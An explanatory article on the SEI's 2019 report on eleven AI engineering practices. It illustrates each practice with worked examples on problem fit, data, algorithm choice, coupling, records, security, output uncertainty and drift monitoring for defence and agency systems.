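# The SEI report "AI Engineering: 11 Foundational Practices"

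## What the report is and whom it addresses

*AI Engineering: 11 Foundational Practices* is a report on how to build and maintain software systems that contain artificial intelligence. Angela Horneman, Andrew Mellinger and Ipek Ozkaya wrote it for the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, which published it in 2019. The subtitle describes it as recommendations for decision makers from experts in software engineering, cybersecurity and applied AI. The report is about 2,000 words long, including legal notices. The authors say their work in the three fields informed the advice, but the report has no reference list, case studies or data.

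*AI Engineering: 11 Foundational Practices* does not define "AI engineering". Ozkaya (2021) later described it, in the slides *What is Really Different in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems?*, as a field that combines systems engineering, software engineering, computer science and human-centred design. In plainer terms, it means designing, deploying and maintaining AI systems so that they work reliably in real use.

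### The institute and its sponsor

The US Department of Defense paid for the work under its contract with Carnegie Mellon University to run the SEI, which is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). The Congressional Research Service, in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026), describes these centres as institutions that depend on federal support but are operated and managed by contractors. They exist to do research that neither the government nor the private sector can do well enough alone, and each has a long-term relationship with the agency that sponsors it. The Defense Department, the SEI's sponsor, has renewed its contract with the university for a further five years, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission*.

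Under section *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's rulebook for purchasing, an FFRDC has access to government and supplier data beyond what a normal contract would give it, including sensitive and proprietary data. This probably bears on the 2019 report, because SEI staff can look inside government software projects that outsiders never see and may not be free to name them. That access is a decent basis for advice, but readers have to take the advice on trust.

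The Defense Department funded the report, but according to a notice at the end, the views are the authors' own and should not be read as an official government position. The wording is standard (Ozkaya's 2021 slides carry the same notice and contract number), so it does not suggest that anyone in the department disagreed. Because the report is not official policy, the eleven practices bind only the agencies and companies that choose to adopt them. The licence makes adoption fairly easy, since an organisation may adapt the text for internal use if it keeps the copyright and warranty statements.

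### The eleven practices

In the authors' order, though not in their words, the practices are:

1. Check that AI can and should solve the problem, and that nothing simpler would.
2. Put subject experts, data scientists and data architects on the software team.
3. Manage and protect the data for as long as the system runs.
4. Choose an algorithm for the job it has to do, whatever is in fashion.
5. Build security monitoring and countermeasures into the system, and keep evaluating it.
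6. Keep records and versions that allow recovery, tracing and justification of outputs.
7. Use people's experience of the system to check and improve it.
8. Design for output that is uncertain and needs interpretation.
9. Keep components loosely coupled, so that a team can replace one without rebuilding the rest.
10. Commit enough time, money and expertise for constant change.
11. Treat ethics as a matter of both software design and policy.

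### An AI system is still a software system

Most of the advice concerns machine learning, a way of making software in which a computer works out a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it. The examples are called training data, and the procedure for extracting the rule is called the algorithm. The resulting component is the model, which turns a new input into an output such as a prediction or a score.

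Suppose an army depot wants to predict which truck engines will fail within the next month. (This example is not from the report.) The training data would be old sensor readings matched to repair records. The model would take today's readings from one truck and return a probability of failure. The depot would also need a lot of ordinary software around the model, including a program to collect the readings, a database, a screen for the mechanics, log-in controls, and a link to the system that orders spare parts.

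Horneman and colleagues start from the premise that an AI system is a software-intensive system, so the established principles of good software engineering apply to it. A team should deliver working functions on time, design for the requirements that shape the system's structure, such as security, reliability and the ability to handle more users, and plan to sustain the system for its entire life. They argue against the impression that AI systems are easy to implement, which they blame on machine-learning libraries and off-the-shelf products. Getting a model may well be easy, but they have in mind systems that the military will use and extend for decades.

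For guidance on modern practice, "AI Engineering: 11 Foundational Practices" refers readers to the *Ten Commandments of Software* (2019) by the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the US Department of Defense. Its principles for how the department should buy and maintain software include starting small and ending failing projects quickly, automating tests so that critical updates go out within weeks, obtaining the source code of purpose-built systems, and treating security as a first-order concern in design.

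Ozkaya's slides give one argument for the premise, quoting a 2015 paper by Sculley and colleagues which says that machine-learning code makes up only a small fraction of a real machine-learning system and that the infrastructure around it is vast. If so, many failures should have little to do with the model's mathematics. Ozkaya, Grace Lewis and Stephany Bellomo found such cases in interviews they conducted. Some systems performed poorly in the field because the computing resources used for testing the model differed from those in operation, a fault any experienced software engineer would recognise.

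Software engineering methods may not carry over to AI systems. Programmers can test conventional software against a specification because the expected output is written down and the same input normally produces it. A learned model has an error rate, and its makers often cannot predict where the errors will fall. Ozkaya addressed this concern in a 2020 magazine article whose abstract appears in Novak (2021), *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) Acquisition and Policy Implications*, an SEI white paper. She conceded that AI systems are hard to test and verify, and answered that they are "just like" conventional ones "until they're not". The 2019 report seems best read the same way, with software engineering as a team's starting point and more work required in certain places.

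*Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi, Begel and colleagues, 2019), published the same year by researchers outside the SEI, studied software teams at Microsoft as they built AI applications. It reports that the push to add AI had forced organisations to evolve their development processes. This fits the SEI report's premise, since those organisations were adapting their existing processes, but it doesn't show that following the SEI's advice leads to better systems.

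### Four concerns that AI makes worse

Horneman and colleagues list four concerns that they call "exaggerated" in AI systems, particularly those with machine-learning components. The word implies that conventional software has these problems too, in a milder form. The report gives each concern only a sentence or two, so the examples have to come from the depot.

**Uncertainty in components and output.** The depot's model returns 0.7 for a certain truck. If its scores are accurate, about seventy of every hundred trucks with that score will break down within the month, but nobody can say which ones. Unlike with a payroll program, somebody therefore has to decide how high a score must be before a mechanic opens the engine. If an inspection always prevents a breakdown and costs a fifth as much as one, inspecting pays whenever the score is above 0.2.

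The model itself is another source of uncertainty. Developers usually train a model on many examples and then test it on similar ones it has not seen. Novak describes an experiment in which Google researchers trained fifty versions of an image-recognition model the same way. All fifty did well on the ordinary test, but their results on harder stress tests differed wildly, and some versions that coped with pixelated pictures did poorly on high-contrast ones. So two models may behave quite differently in use even when a buyer can't tell them apart by their scores on the ordinary test.

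The parts of an AI system change at different speeds. The depot might retrain its model every month, redesign the mechanics' screen every few years and keep the same sensors for a decade. Sometimes a new model will work without other changes, but sometimes it will need a reading that the database has no field for. "AI Engineering: 11 Foundational Practices" says only that frequent changes in data and models may or may not require changes elsewhere. This is accurate, but it doesn't help the team predict when other parts will need to change, so they have to check each time.

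One reason models change so often is drift, a change in the data or the world that makes a model less accurate than it was in testing. Novak, who calls it data shift, distinguishes three forms, all of which could happen at the depot. The inputs can change, as when the trucks move from a temperate base to a desert. The frequency of the outcome can change, as when an ageing fleet starts to break down more often. The relationship between input and outcome can also change. After a switch to a new engine part, for example, a vibration that used to precede failure may be harmless. In each case the software runs as before but its predictions get worse, usually gradually, so a team that isn't measuring accuracy may not notice for a long time.

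Unlike the code for ordering spare parts, the model still needs fresh examples once it works. Before launch, somebody at the depot has to gather years of repair records, reconcile their formats and establish which engines really failed. Much of that work continues after launch, because retraining takes recent data and Novak expects systems in real use to need retraining regularly. When mechanics replace an engine because the model flagged the truck, nobody finds out whether the engine would have failed, so the new records are least informative about the flagged trucks. Horneman and colleagues say that data management will take more resources both at the start and throughout the system's life, but they do not estimate how much more, which is a gap for a reader who has to set a budget.

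Verification and security are harder for the engine model than for the parts-ordering code. Verification checks whether a team built what the specification calls for, and validation checks whether the result does what its users need. A tester can state the right answer in every test case for the parts-ordering code. For the engine model, the tester can state only how often it should be right and on which kinds of truck, and each retraining makes the previous test results out of date. Larger training sets help, though Novak notes that they can still miss unusual cases that nobody thought to include.

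Security gets harder because the attack surface grows, meaning there are more points at which an attacker could affect the system or extract information from it. "AI Engineering: 11 Foundational Practices" attributes this to frequently changing data and the nature of models. At the depot, a person with permission to enter repair records could file false ones, and the next version of the model might then overlook a particular fault. A code review would find nothing, because the attacker would not have changed any code.

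The report does not match these concerns to its numbered practices, but the connections are fairly easy to draw. Designing for ambiguous output (practice 8) addresses the uncertainty. Version records and loose coupling (6 and 9) help with parts that change at different speeds. Data management and long-term resources (3 and 10) help with the cost of data, and continued monitoring by security staff and users (5 and 7) helps with verification and attacks. The other four practices cover whether to use AI at all, whom to put on the team, which algorithm to pick and what is ethically acceptable, and a manager would face some version of those choices in any large software project.

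### Who the decision makers are

Horneman and colleagues call their readers only "decision makers." They open with the Defense Department's growing interest in machine learning as a way to make faster and more accurate decisions in support of its missions, so they are presumably writing first for someone in or near the department who approves, funds or oversees such a system. The level of detail fits that reader. The authors recommend no particular tools and set no numerical thresholds, and a programmer would learn little from them about how to write software.

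Little of the report's advice is specific to the military, and a manager at a bank or a hospital could use nearly all of it. The examples of ethical issues include facial recognition, credit decisions and hiring as well as autonomous military drones.

The report serves military readers less well than civilian ones in one respect. It says that acquisition (how the department buys systems) and operations bring additional considerations for defence missions, but leaves both to future reports. An official drafting a contract will therefore find nothing on who should own the training data, or on how to accept delivery of a model that the supplier will keep retraining. A February 2021 paper by Novak covers some of these topics, including data rights and the department's purchasing procedures, but Novak did not present it as the promised sequel.

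Horneman and colleagues do not mention any intelligence agencies. The documented connection dates from October 2020, when the Software Engineering Institute (2020) announced that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees those agencies, would sponsor an SEI initiative on AI engineering. Novak's sponsor a few months later was an official of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Both sponsorships came after the 2019 report, and neither is evidence that Horneman and colleagues were writing for intelligence officers.

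## Deciding whether to use AI and what to commit

Five of the eleven practices come up before a team has built much: whether the problem suits AI (practice 1), who works on it (2), what data they have (3), which algorithm they use (4), and how much time, money and expertise the organisation commits (10). Horneman and colleagues give each a short paragraph but don't explain how a manager could tell whether a team had followed the advice, so the checks suggested here for each practice are not theirs.

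### Whether the problem needs AI

Under practice 1, a team defines the problem and the outcome it wants, makes sure it has data from which a system could infer that outcome, and then verifies that nothing simpler would work. "AI Engineering: 11 Foundational Practices" says this is because AI is often a more complex and less efficient answer to problems that may already have other solutions. The paragraph on this practice only compares AI with simpler tools, although its heading says that AI "should" solve the problem, which sounds partly ethical. The report covers ethics under practice 11.

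Suppose an agency receives 10,000 aerial images a day, and 100 of them show something an analyst needs to see. The agency is comparing a trained model with a simple rule that flags any image that differs enough from the previous one of the same place.

| Per day | Simple rule | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant images found | 80 | 95 | 15 more |
| False alarms | 99 | 495 | 396 more |
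| Images an analyst must check | 179 | 590 | 411 more |

The model raises 396 more false alarms a day than the rule and makes 15 more finds. Analysts have to check the finds too, so they do 411 more checks, or about 27 per extra find. The model is therefore worth using only if a find is worth more than about 27 checks. If a check takes two minutes and costs $2, that is about $55 per find and almost 14 more hours of analysts' time every day. Finding a leaking gas pipeline is worth more than that, but the agency should keep the rule for faded road markings that the next survey will catch anyway.

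If the model also costs $1,500 a day more to run than the rule, each of the 15 extra finds costs another $100, and the break-even value rises to about $155.

Summary figures can hide all this. On average, each of the model's finds takes only about six checks, which looks quite good. Accuracy is an even worse guide. The rule classifies 98.8% of the images correctly and the model 95%, but a program that never flags anything scores 99%.

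A manager should ask for a page that states what the system must find, the consequences of a miss and of a false alarm, and how well the simplest workable alternative performed on the same images. If nobody has tried that alternative, the team hasn't followed practice 1.

Neglect of this practice seems to be common. Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues surveyed 188 practitioners in 25 countries for *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024). Respondents rated understanding the problem as both the most relevant and the most complex phase of a project, yet about 17% said they did not document requirements at all. They named difficulties in understanding the problem most often as the most critical cause of project failure, ahead of data quality and customers' expectations.

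These are opinions, and people who build models may be inclined to blame the instructions they were given. But RAND, an American research institute, got similar answers when it interviewed 65 AI experts, as described in ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?*. According to TechRadar's *Doomed to fail?*, the top reason for failure was that stakeholders and technical staff poorly understood and communicated what the project was for. The problem may only become apparent late. INFORMS (2026), a professional association for operations research and analytics, describes systems that work but nobody uses, often because they never solved the right problem.

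### Who has to be on the team

Under practice 2, the team should include subject experts, data scientists, data architects and people who understand hardware and software architecture. At the agency, the subject expert is an analyst who knows what a relevant image looks like. The data architect decides how images, labels and results move through the system and where they are stored. Horneman and colleagues want these people "highly integrated", so it presumably isn't enough for an expert to attend one meeting at the start.

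Morales, Reynolds and colleagues at the SEI (2025) describe what happens otherwise in *Observations in Establishing AI Practices in Highly Regulated Environments*. They spent several years observing large, well-funded AI projects in places with strict rules on access and sharing. Teams there had limited contact with customers and subject experts, so they learned little about what their models should not do. Their test sets contained examples of what the model should find and often left out everything else. At the agency, the model would find 95 of 100 relevant images in a test like that and raise no false alarms, because the test would leave out the 9,900 irrelevant images. The analysts would see the 495 false alarms from those images on their first day using the model.

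The survey by Kalinowski and colleagues suggests that specialists in user requirements are often absent. Respondents said project leads (56%) and data scientists (55%) handled requirements far more often than business analysts (30%) or requirements engineers (11%). Arvind Karunakaran, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail*, suspects that in-house projects go wrong during early contact between developers and other employees.

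To check whether a team has followed practice 2, a manager could look at how much of each expert's week the project has secured, and at a sample of the model's errors that an expert has reviewed. Both are better evidence than an organisation chart. The manager could also ask two analysts to label the same 200 images separately. If they often disagree about which images matter, the model has no consistent distinction to learn, and the team needs to go back to practice 1.

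An organization that buys its AI system from a contractor still needs experts. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that some officials had trouble getting access to data scientists who could evaluate contractors' proposals.

### Data, and three ways it goes wrong

Practice 3 requires a team to take in, clean, protect, monitor and validate its data while watching for possible bias, attackers and changes in the environment. Horneman and colleagues warn that this work can use up a project's time and resources. Practitioners surveyed by Kalinowski and colleagues attributed about 34% of project effort to collecting and preparing data, roughly twice the share for creating the model.

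The 2019 report names several failures, including a change of format that breaks the ingest function, the program that reads incoming data. Suppose the company supplying the agency's images swaps the order of latitude and longitude. Somebody will notice the same day if the program crashes, but if it keeps running, it will file every image under the wrong location, and the simple rule will compare each one with a picture of somewhere else. The remedy is an automatic check that compares each delivery with a written description of the expected format, ranges and volume, and stops the process when something doesn't match. A manager can test the check by having someone submit a deliberately malformed file.

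Attackers can also inject data into a training set, which the report says can cause an incorrect model or a data leak. To guard against this, the team has to know where each record came from and who could have altered it. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends tracing a dataset's sources, creators and licences and using digital signatures to establish its origin. A signature shows who supplied a record and that nobody has changed it since, but the record may still be false. The team therefore also needs trusted test images that outsiders cannot alter, and should run each new model on them before release.

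To check, a manager can ask the team to list all the records from one supplier and retrain the model without them. A team that can't do this would struggle to recover from an attack. Existing security rules may not require this. In the projects Morales and colleagues observed, the rules covered malware and flaws in the code but not the data used for training and testing.

The report also mentions data with too few examples of a class that matters. If four of the agency's 100 relevant images show landslides, the model can miss all four and still find 95 of the 100. Counting the examples of each class and reporting results for each one separately would expose this problem. Even separate results are uncertain when a class has few examples. If a test contains ten landslides and the model finds nine, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 56% to nearly 100%.

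The first sign of trouble may be a long wait for data. Morales and colleagues found that very few projects got the data they wanted. Data owners had little motivation to share, approvals took impractically long, and some data arrived with missing or unusable labels. A manager should want written permission to use the data, and a sample of it, before paying for a model.

*Your AI Budget Is Growing. Your Returns Aren't. Here's Why*, by the consultancy Bain, draws on a survey of 951 respondents and names unreliable access to a company's own data as the main reason AI programmes underperform. Yet companies that met their targets cited data as a barrier slightly more often than those that missed them (44% against 40%). Bain thinks the successful companies felt the problem more because they were deploying at scale. Complaints about data therefore don't necessarily mean that a project is failing.

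### Choosing an algorithm

To help a team match the algorithm to the job, as practice 4 asks, Horneman and colleagues list four dimensions on which algorithms differ:

- **Type of problem.** Some algorithms sort items into known categories, some predict a quantity, and some look for groups that nobody has defined in advance. The agency needs categories.
- **Detail of the output.** One algorithm might return only "relevant", while another returns a score or an outline around the object. An outline would probably make each check quicker, which lowers the value a find needs to have.
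- **Interpretability.** A person can read a short decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, from top to bottom. Nobody can read a large neural network, with its millions of learned numbers, in that way. This matters if the agency has to justify its inspections in court.
- **Robustness to adversaries.** The report mentions manipulated training data and interference with a feedback loop. If the agency's model retrains on the images that analysts dismiss, somebody could stage harmless scenes that look like the real thing until the model learns to ignore both.

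These can conflict, and the report doesn't rank them. It also covers accuracy, speed and running cost only with a general phrase about business and engineering needs. As proof, a manager should see a short record that compares at least two candidates, one of them simple, on the same test data and gives the reasons for the choice. It is a bad sign if a proposal names the algorithm before defining the problem.

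Choosing the wrong algorithm may do less damage than getting the earlier practices wrong. Kalinowski and colleagues found that selecting the algorithm was among the most frequently reported problems in creating a model. But INFORMS cites three studies, including RAND's, that all found analytics projects fail for recurring reasons unrelated to the sophistication of the algorithm. A manager with little time should probably focus on practice 1.

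### Buying a model instead of training one

The advice on data and algorithms mostly seems written for organisations that train their own models. Many organisations now buy access to a general-purpose model, which a supplier has trained on very broad data to do many tasks. The agency could start sending its images to one of these immediately and save the cost of training, but if the bought model raised as many alarms, the analysts would still have 411 more images to check each day.

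Practice 3 changes the most. The agency can't count the landslides or look for malicious records in the supplier's training data, but it can ask for documents. Crichton and colleagues, whose guide emphasises generative AI, recommend an AI bill of materials, which lists a system's components, and a model card, which describes a model's training, evaluation and intended use. They also recommend assessing the supply-chain risks of upstream AI providers. These documents are useful, but a supplier usually writes its own, and a buyer who can't see the data can do little to check them.

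The agency's own labelled images therefore become more important as a test set. The agency should keep them private, because a supplier may have trained its model on any public set, and should report results by class as before. It also has to protect the data it sends out. Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026) lists the protection of government data and intellectual property among the difficulties GAO found. The contract should at least specify whether the supplier may keep the agency's images or train on them.

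Under practice 4, the agency now compares models and suppliers instead of picking an algorithm. The report's four dimensions still apply, but the first, problem type, rules out fewer candidates because a general-purpose model can handle many types of problem. Such a model can also write a fluent explanation of its answer, but the agency shouldn't count this as interpretability, because the explanation may not describe how the model reached the answer.

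Cost should be a fifth dimension. Suppliers increasingly charge by the token, a small unit of what a model reads or produces. According to McKinsey's *The cost of intelligence*, a system's token use can vary up to 30-fold on the same task. McKinsey advises companies to send each task to the cheapest model that does it well enough. Rita Sallam, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, similarly warned against "using a Ferrari when a Kia will do" when speaking to CIO Dive. McKinsey also observes that users often default to premium models or familiar tools because they don't know the trade-offs, which is much the same mistake as choosing an algorithm for its popularity.

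### Time, money and the "nine out of ten" claim

In Practice 10, Horneman and colleagues call for resources that are larger at the start, scale up quickly and continue for the life of the system. These resources include computing, storage, bandwidth, expertise and time. In support, they write that teams "significantly underestimate resources needed nine out of ten times", but they give no source and don't say how large an underestimate they count as significant.

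The best measured evidence on cost overruns concerns IT projects in general. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compared estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. Overruns and underruns were about equally frequent, and the median project cost as much as estimated. The mean cost was 1.8 times the estimate because a minority of projects ran far over. Roughly one in ten (495 projects) cost more than twice the estimate. The article also cites a Defense Department figure that only 35% of its IT projects were within budget in fiscal year 2020, which is a poor record but well short of nine failures in ten.

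This doesn't refute the claim, because the dataset leaves out cancelled projects and the costs of maintenance and operation, where much of the spending is expected according to practice 10. The projects also predate most current use of machine learning. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect, too, that firms willing to share their records perform better than the rest.

Some recent AI surveys report figures close to nine in ten. In McKinsey's, 93% of respondents said they had exceeded their AI budgets, but the sample was only 75 people, surveyed in May 2026, according to MarketScale's *60% of agentic AI costs go to response refinement*. Mavvrik's *AI Bill Shock Hits the Boardroom* (2026) reports that 89% of 396 organisations missed their AI cost forecasts by more than 10%. Those misses could be in either direction, and Mavvrik sells AI cost-control software. Both surveys asked about total AI spending,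 so a company with twenty projects could exceed its budget because of one. They also came seven years after the SEI report, so neither can be its source.

Failure rates don't help either. The often-repeated figure that 80% of AI projects fail comes from other research that RAND cited, as ITPro makes clear. A Software Engineering Institute (2021) webcast announcement cited unnamed "recent estimates" that around 85% never reach implementation. Participants in Kalinowski and colleagues' survey said that about 45% of their projects had reached production, which implies a failure rate that is still high but much lower than these figures. In any case, a project can fail for reasons unrelated to its budget.

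"Nine out of ten" is best read as the authors' impression from experience, because none of this evidence supports it as a measured rate. It isn't suitable as a statistic in a business case.

The weaker claim, that AI work is hard to estimate, has better support. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) reports that practitioners struggled to estimate work on data and models, and often resorted to timeboxing, which means setting a time limit and seeing what they could achieve within it. A model may not improve, or may get worse, after a lot of effort. Research hasn't yet produced a reliable method. *Agile Management for Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 27 papers on managing such projects and found only one experiment among them.

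For a manager, the fat tail in Flyvbjerg's data is probably more useful than any headline rate. The estimates in that dataset typically included a contingency of no more than 15%, far too little for a project that doubled in cost. It is safer to release money in stages, set a performance target for each stage, and decide in advance what result would end the project. A budget with a line for every year of operation and the names of people who will still be working on the system after launch would show that a team has followed practice 10.

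Teams often neglect maintenance when they hand a model over. In the projects that Morales and colleagues observed, teams aimed to deploy the model and leave everything afterwards to others, and there was no process for retraining it. With a bought model, high costs may come much sooner. ITPro's *IT leaders are being stung by "unexpected" AI costs* describes a company believed to have spent its entire annual AI budget in four months, and names Uber among the firms that have since capped their token use.

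## Designing, securing and running the system

The other six practices concern the software around the model and the years after launch. The agency with 10,000 aerial images a day can illustrate most of them. At launch, its model flags 590 images a day for analysts to check.

### Loose coupling

Practice 9 aims for components that can be replaced. Horneman and colleagues say this is harder to achieve in AI systems because the components become entangled through the data they share, often in ways nobody planned.

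Suppose the agency's model gives each image a score from 0 to 1 and stores it in a shared database. Without telling the model's developers, another team writes a program that reads the database and orders a drone flight over any site that scores above 0.8, about 40 a day. The developers later train a new model that does equally well on the test images but gives lower scores, so only three images a day exceed 0.8. They lower their own alarm cut-off to match and release the new model. Because the scores are still between 0 and 1, the flight program runs without an error, but it orders about 37 fewer flights a day, and nobody may notice until an inspector wonders why photographs have not arrived.

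The format of the scores stayed the same and only the meaning of 0.8 changed, so a fixed format wouldn't have prevented this. The developers could publish a category such as "urgent" instead of a score and keep the cut-off inside their own component, where they can reset it for each new model. They also need a list of the programs that read the output, so they can test those programs with the new model before the switch.

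Loose coupling has drawbacks, because categories discard detail that another team may want and every extra layer takes work to build and maintain. The agency therefore has to choose which parts it expects to replace, probably the model and the image supplier before the database. To check the coupling, a manager could ask the team to replace the model with the simple rule in a test copy of the system. If other programs then need rewriting, the coupling is too tight. It may also be too tight if a figure elsewhere in the agency jumps on the day a new model is released.

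Pons and Ozkaya (2019) describe the problem in *Priority Quality Attributes for Engineering AI-enabled Systems* as "changing anything changes everything." In slides on the same work, they advise teams to separate changes to the model from changes to the rest of the system, and to plan for new data that forces a model update outside the normal schedule. Separate releases also make faults easier to trace. If the agency launches a new model and a new screen on the same day and performance drops, it won't know which one caused it.

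Pons and Ozkaya, both at the SEI, name five qualities that they think matter most for AI in the public sector:

- security, including protection against attacks through the data
- privacy, meaning people's control over the collection, use and disclosure of information about them
- data centricity, or designing the software around how the data is structured and how it behaves
- sustainability, which requires updating a system whose parts change at different speeds
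- explainability, so that users can understand how the system reached a result

They concede that no design can be best on every quality. For example, if the agency keeps every image for years, it can explain old decisions more easily but has more private data to lose. They support the list with argument and examples from health care. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) criticises this and similar lists for not separating the qualities of a machine-learning component from those of the whole system. That distinction matters for the drone flights, where the system failed even though the new model was as good as the old one.

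### Checkpoints and records

Practice 6 calls for the records an agency would need if a landowner asked why its inspectors came to his property six months earlier.

If the agency replaces its model on the first of each month, it can store every version with its dates of use. The team can then use the inspection date to find the March model and run the stored image through it again. Horneman and colleagues say this may be enough for models that change periodically. It would not be enough if the agency ran two versions side by side, or if some servers received the new model a day late.

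A model that learns from every analyst's decision could change 590 times a day, so there would be no single March model to look up. The team has to record exactly which version of the model scored each image. If the model takes up 500 megabytes, saving a copy after every change would fill about 295 gigabytes a day. The team could instead save one copy a night and an ordered list of the changes. This works only if repeating the changes produces exactly the same model, and random steps in training can prevent that.

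The agency could also collect the day's decisions and update the model once each night. It would then have at most one new version per day, each with a known date, and would probably lose little by waiting a few hours. A team that wants continual learning should have to explain why a nightly update isn't good enough.

Horneman and colleagues don't specify what a record should contain. For the agency, a useful log entry would hold:

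- the image's identifier, the time, and the location of the stored original
- the versions of the model and of its training data
- the version of the software that prepared the image
- the score, and the alarm cut-off in force at the time
- the analyst who checked the image, the decision, and any action that followed

The alarm threshold is easy to forget, but without knowing if it was 0.5 or 0.6 that day, the agency can't tell whether a score of 0.55 set off an alarm. If the agency buys a model, it should also ask for a fixed version, since the supplier may change the model without changing its name.

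Such a log shows which model produced the score but not why. Pons and Ozkaya suggest storing information about the intermediate stages of a prediction and showing it to users. Some algorithms can also report how much each feature of the data contributed. In 2019, Pons and Ozkaya regarded explaining the predictions of deep learning models, which are neural networks with many layers, as an open research problem.

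Pons and Ozkaya also describe how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dealt with changing models in medical software. Many of the AI products it had cleared by then were "locked", meaning that the same input always gave the same result and the algorithm did not change with use. They call locking a compromise that public bodies could work with until better methods arrive. Locking a model also makes the records much simpler.

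To check practice 6, a manager can pick an alarm from six months ago and ask the team to reproduce its score. The manager can also time how long the team takes to restore last month's model, which may be difficult if the image format has changed since then.

### Security

Practice 5 calls for monitoring and countermeasures inside the system, and for evaluation that continues after launch because attacks and defences develop quickly. Horneman and colleagues write that the attack surface is larger partly because it is hard to understand how complex models work and depend on their data.

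Apart from false training data, Pons and Ozkaya name two kinds of attack. With an adversarial input, an attacker manipulates what the model sees to make it give the wrong answer. For example, a company dumping waste illegally might cover the site so that the model gives it a low score. In model stealing, an attacker reconstructs the model or its training data, which can expose personal information. Pons and Ozkaya add that fuzzing, a standard test that feeds a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs, cannot ensure the security of these systems. One reason is presumably that a wrong score is harder to notice than a crash.

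The countermeasures involve trade-offs. If the agency hides the score from outside users and shows them only whether an image raised an alarm, the model is harder to copy, but honest users lose information that would help them interpret the result.

A recent theft showed that attackers can use a company's internal AI tools against it, a risk that Horneman and colleagues don't discuss. In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The company's first statement, *Security Incident Update*, pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop. Four days later it published a fuller account, which Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) summarises. Nine days before the theft, the attackers had used a compromised computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two developers' systems. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack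 exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* also warns about companies' own tools.

It is unclear how much the tool mattered, because Reuters doesn't explain what it did and the attackers first got in through a tampered download and a fake job interview, both familiar methods. But if an AI tool can read files or run commands for an employee, anyone who takes over that employee's computer may be able to use the tool to do the same. Horneman and colleagues wrote mainly about attacks on a model's data and output, so a manager today should also consider the tool's permissions.

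Broad access makes such a tool more useful to staff, so an organization has to choose how much to give it. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026), Binance had loosened some permissions during its AI push and will now limit employees to the information their jobs require.

The theft also shows why practice 5 pairs monitoring with countermeasures. Binance received an internal alert about large transfers, but suspending withdrawals did not stop all of them. Staff had to create new procedures for revoking authorisations while the attack continued, and the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

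At the image agency, a manager could ask who receives an alert at night, then time how long staff take to shut off the AI system and return to the simple rule. If nobody has rehearsed the shutdown, or the team hasn't tested security since the launch, it isn't following practice 5.

### Output that needs interpretation

At launch, only 95 of the model's 590 alarms (16%) are correct. An analyst who reads "relevant object detected" on the screen would probably guess a much higher figure. Under practice 8, the team designs for this uncertainty and helps users judge how reliable an output is. Horneman and colleagues add that the uncertainty may be unacceptable for some missions.

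The agency's screen could show that about one alarm in six is correct, outline the suspicious object and display last month's image beside it. Pons and Ozkaya likewise recommend communicating output in several ways, because interpreting it often requires training in both statistics and the subject.

The agency must also decide what action to take for each range of scores. It might send a crew to a possible gas leak before an analyst reviews the case, but it shouldn't fine a landowner based on a score alone. If two analysts respond differently to the same score, the agency probably hasn't made these decisions or hasn't told its staff.

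A single test result also may not show how uncertain the output is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 general-purpose models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants.

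Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The questions were also unusually hard for models, because the researchers kept only seed questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the result doesn't estimate how often a model fails at everyday work. It shows that one successful demonstration is weak evidence of reliability for a buyer. This matters particularly to the agency because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

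The agency could run its own version of this test by submitting each test image several times, along with slightly cropped or darkened copies, and counting how often all the answers agree. Images that get conflicting answers should go to an analyst. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right than disagreement is that something is wrong, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

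### Feedback from users

Suppose winter comes, and long shadows gradually double the model's false alarms while its finds stay the same.

| Per day | At launch | After drift |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant images flagged | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | 495 | 990 |
| Images to check | 590 | 1,085 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 16% | 9% |
| Analysts' time, at two minutes a check | 20 hours | 36 hours |

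The model still flags 95% of the relevant images, so a test that measured only this would show no problem. But each additional relevant image it finds, compared with the simple rule, now takes about 60 extra checks, up from 27. If the agency's analysts can make only 590 checks a day and take the alarms in no particular order, they will see about 52 of the 95 relevant images the model flags, compared with 80 under the simple rule.

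Practice 7 is meant to catch such changes early by monitoring users' experience for slow responses and falling accuracy. To catch this one, the agency should track both the number of alarms and the share that analysts confirm. The number alone is ambiguous because alarms also rise after a storm, when there is more to find, but the confirmed share would then rise too.

The team should compare current figures with those at launch. If the doubling takes six months, the daily number of false alarms rises by about 19 each week, and chance alone could change the number by more than that from one day to the next. A team that compares each week with the previous one could easily miss the increase.

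Neither measure reveals missed images, because nobody checks what the model doesn't flag. At launch only five of the 9,410 unflagged images are relevant, so an analyst who looked at 200 of them a day would find a relevant one about every nine days. Adding images with known answers and checking whether the model flags them takes less work.

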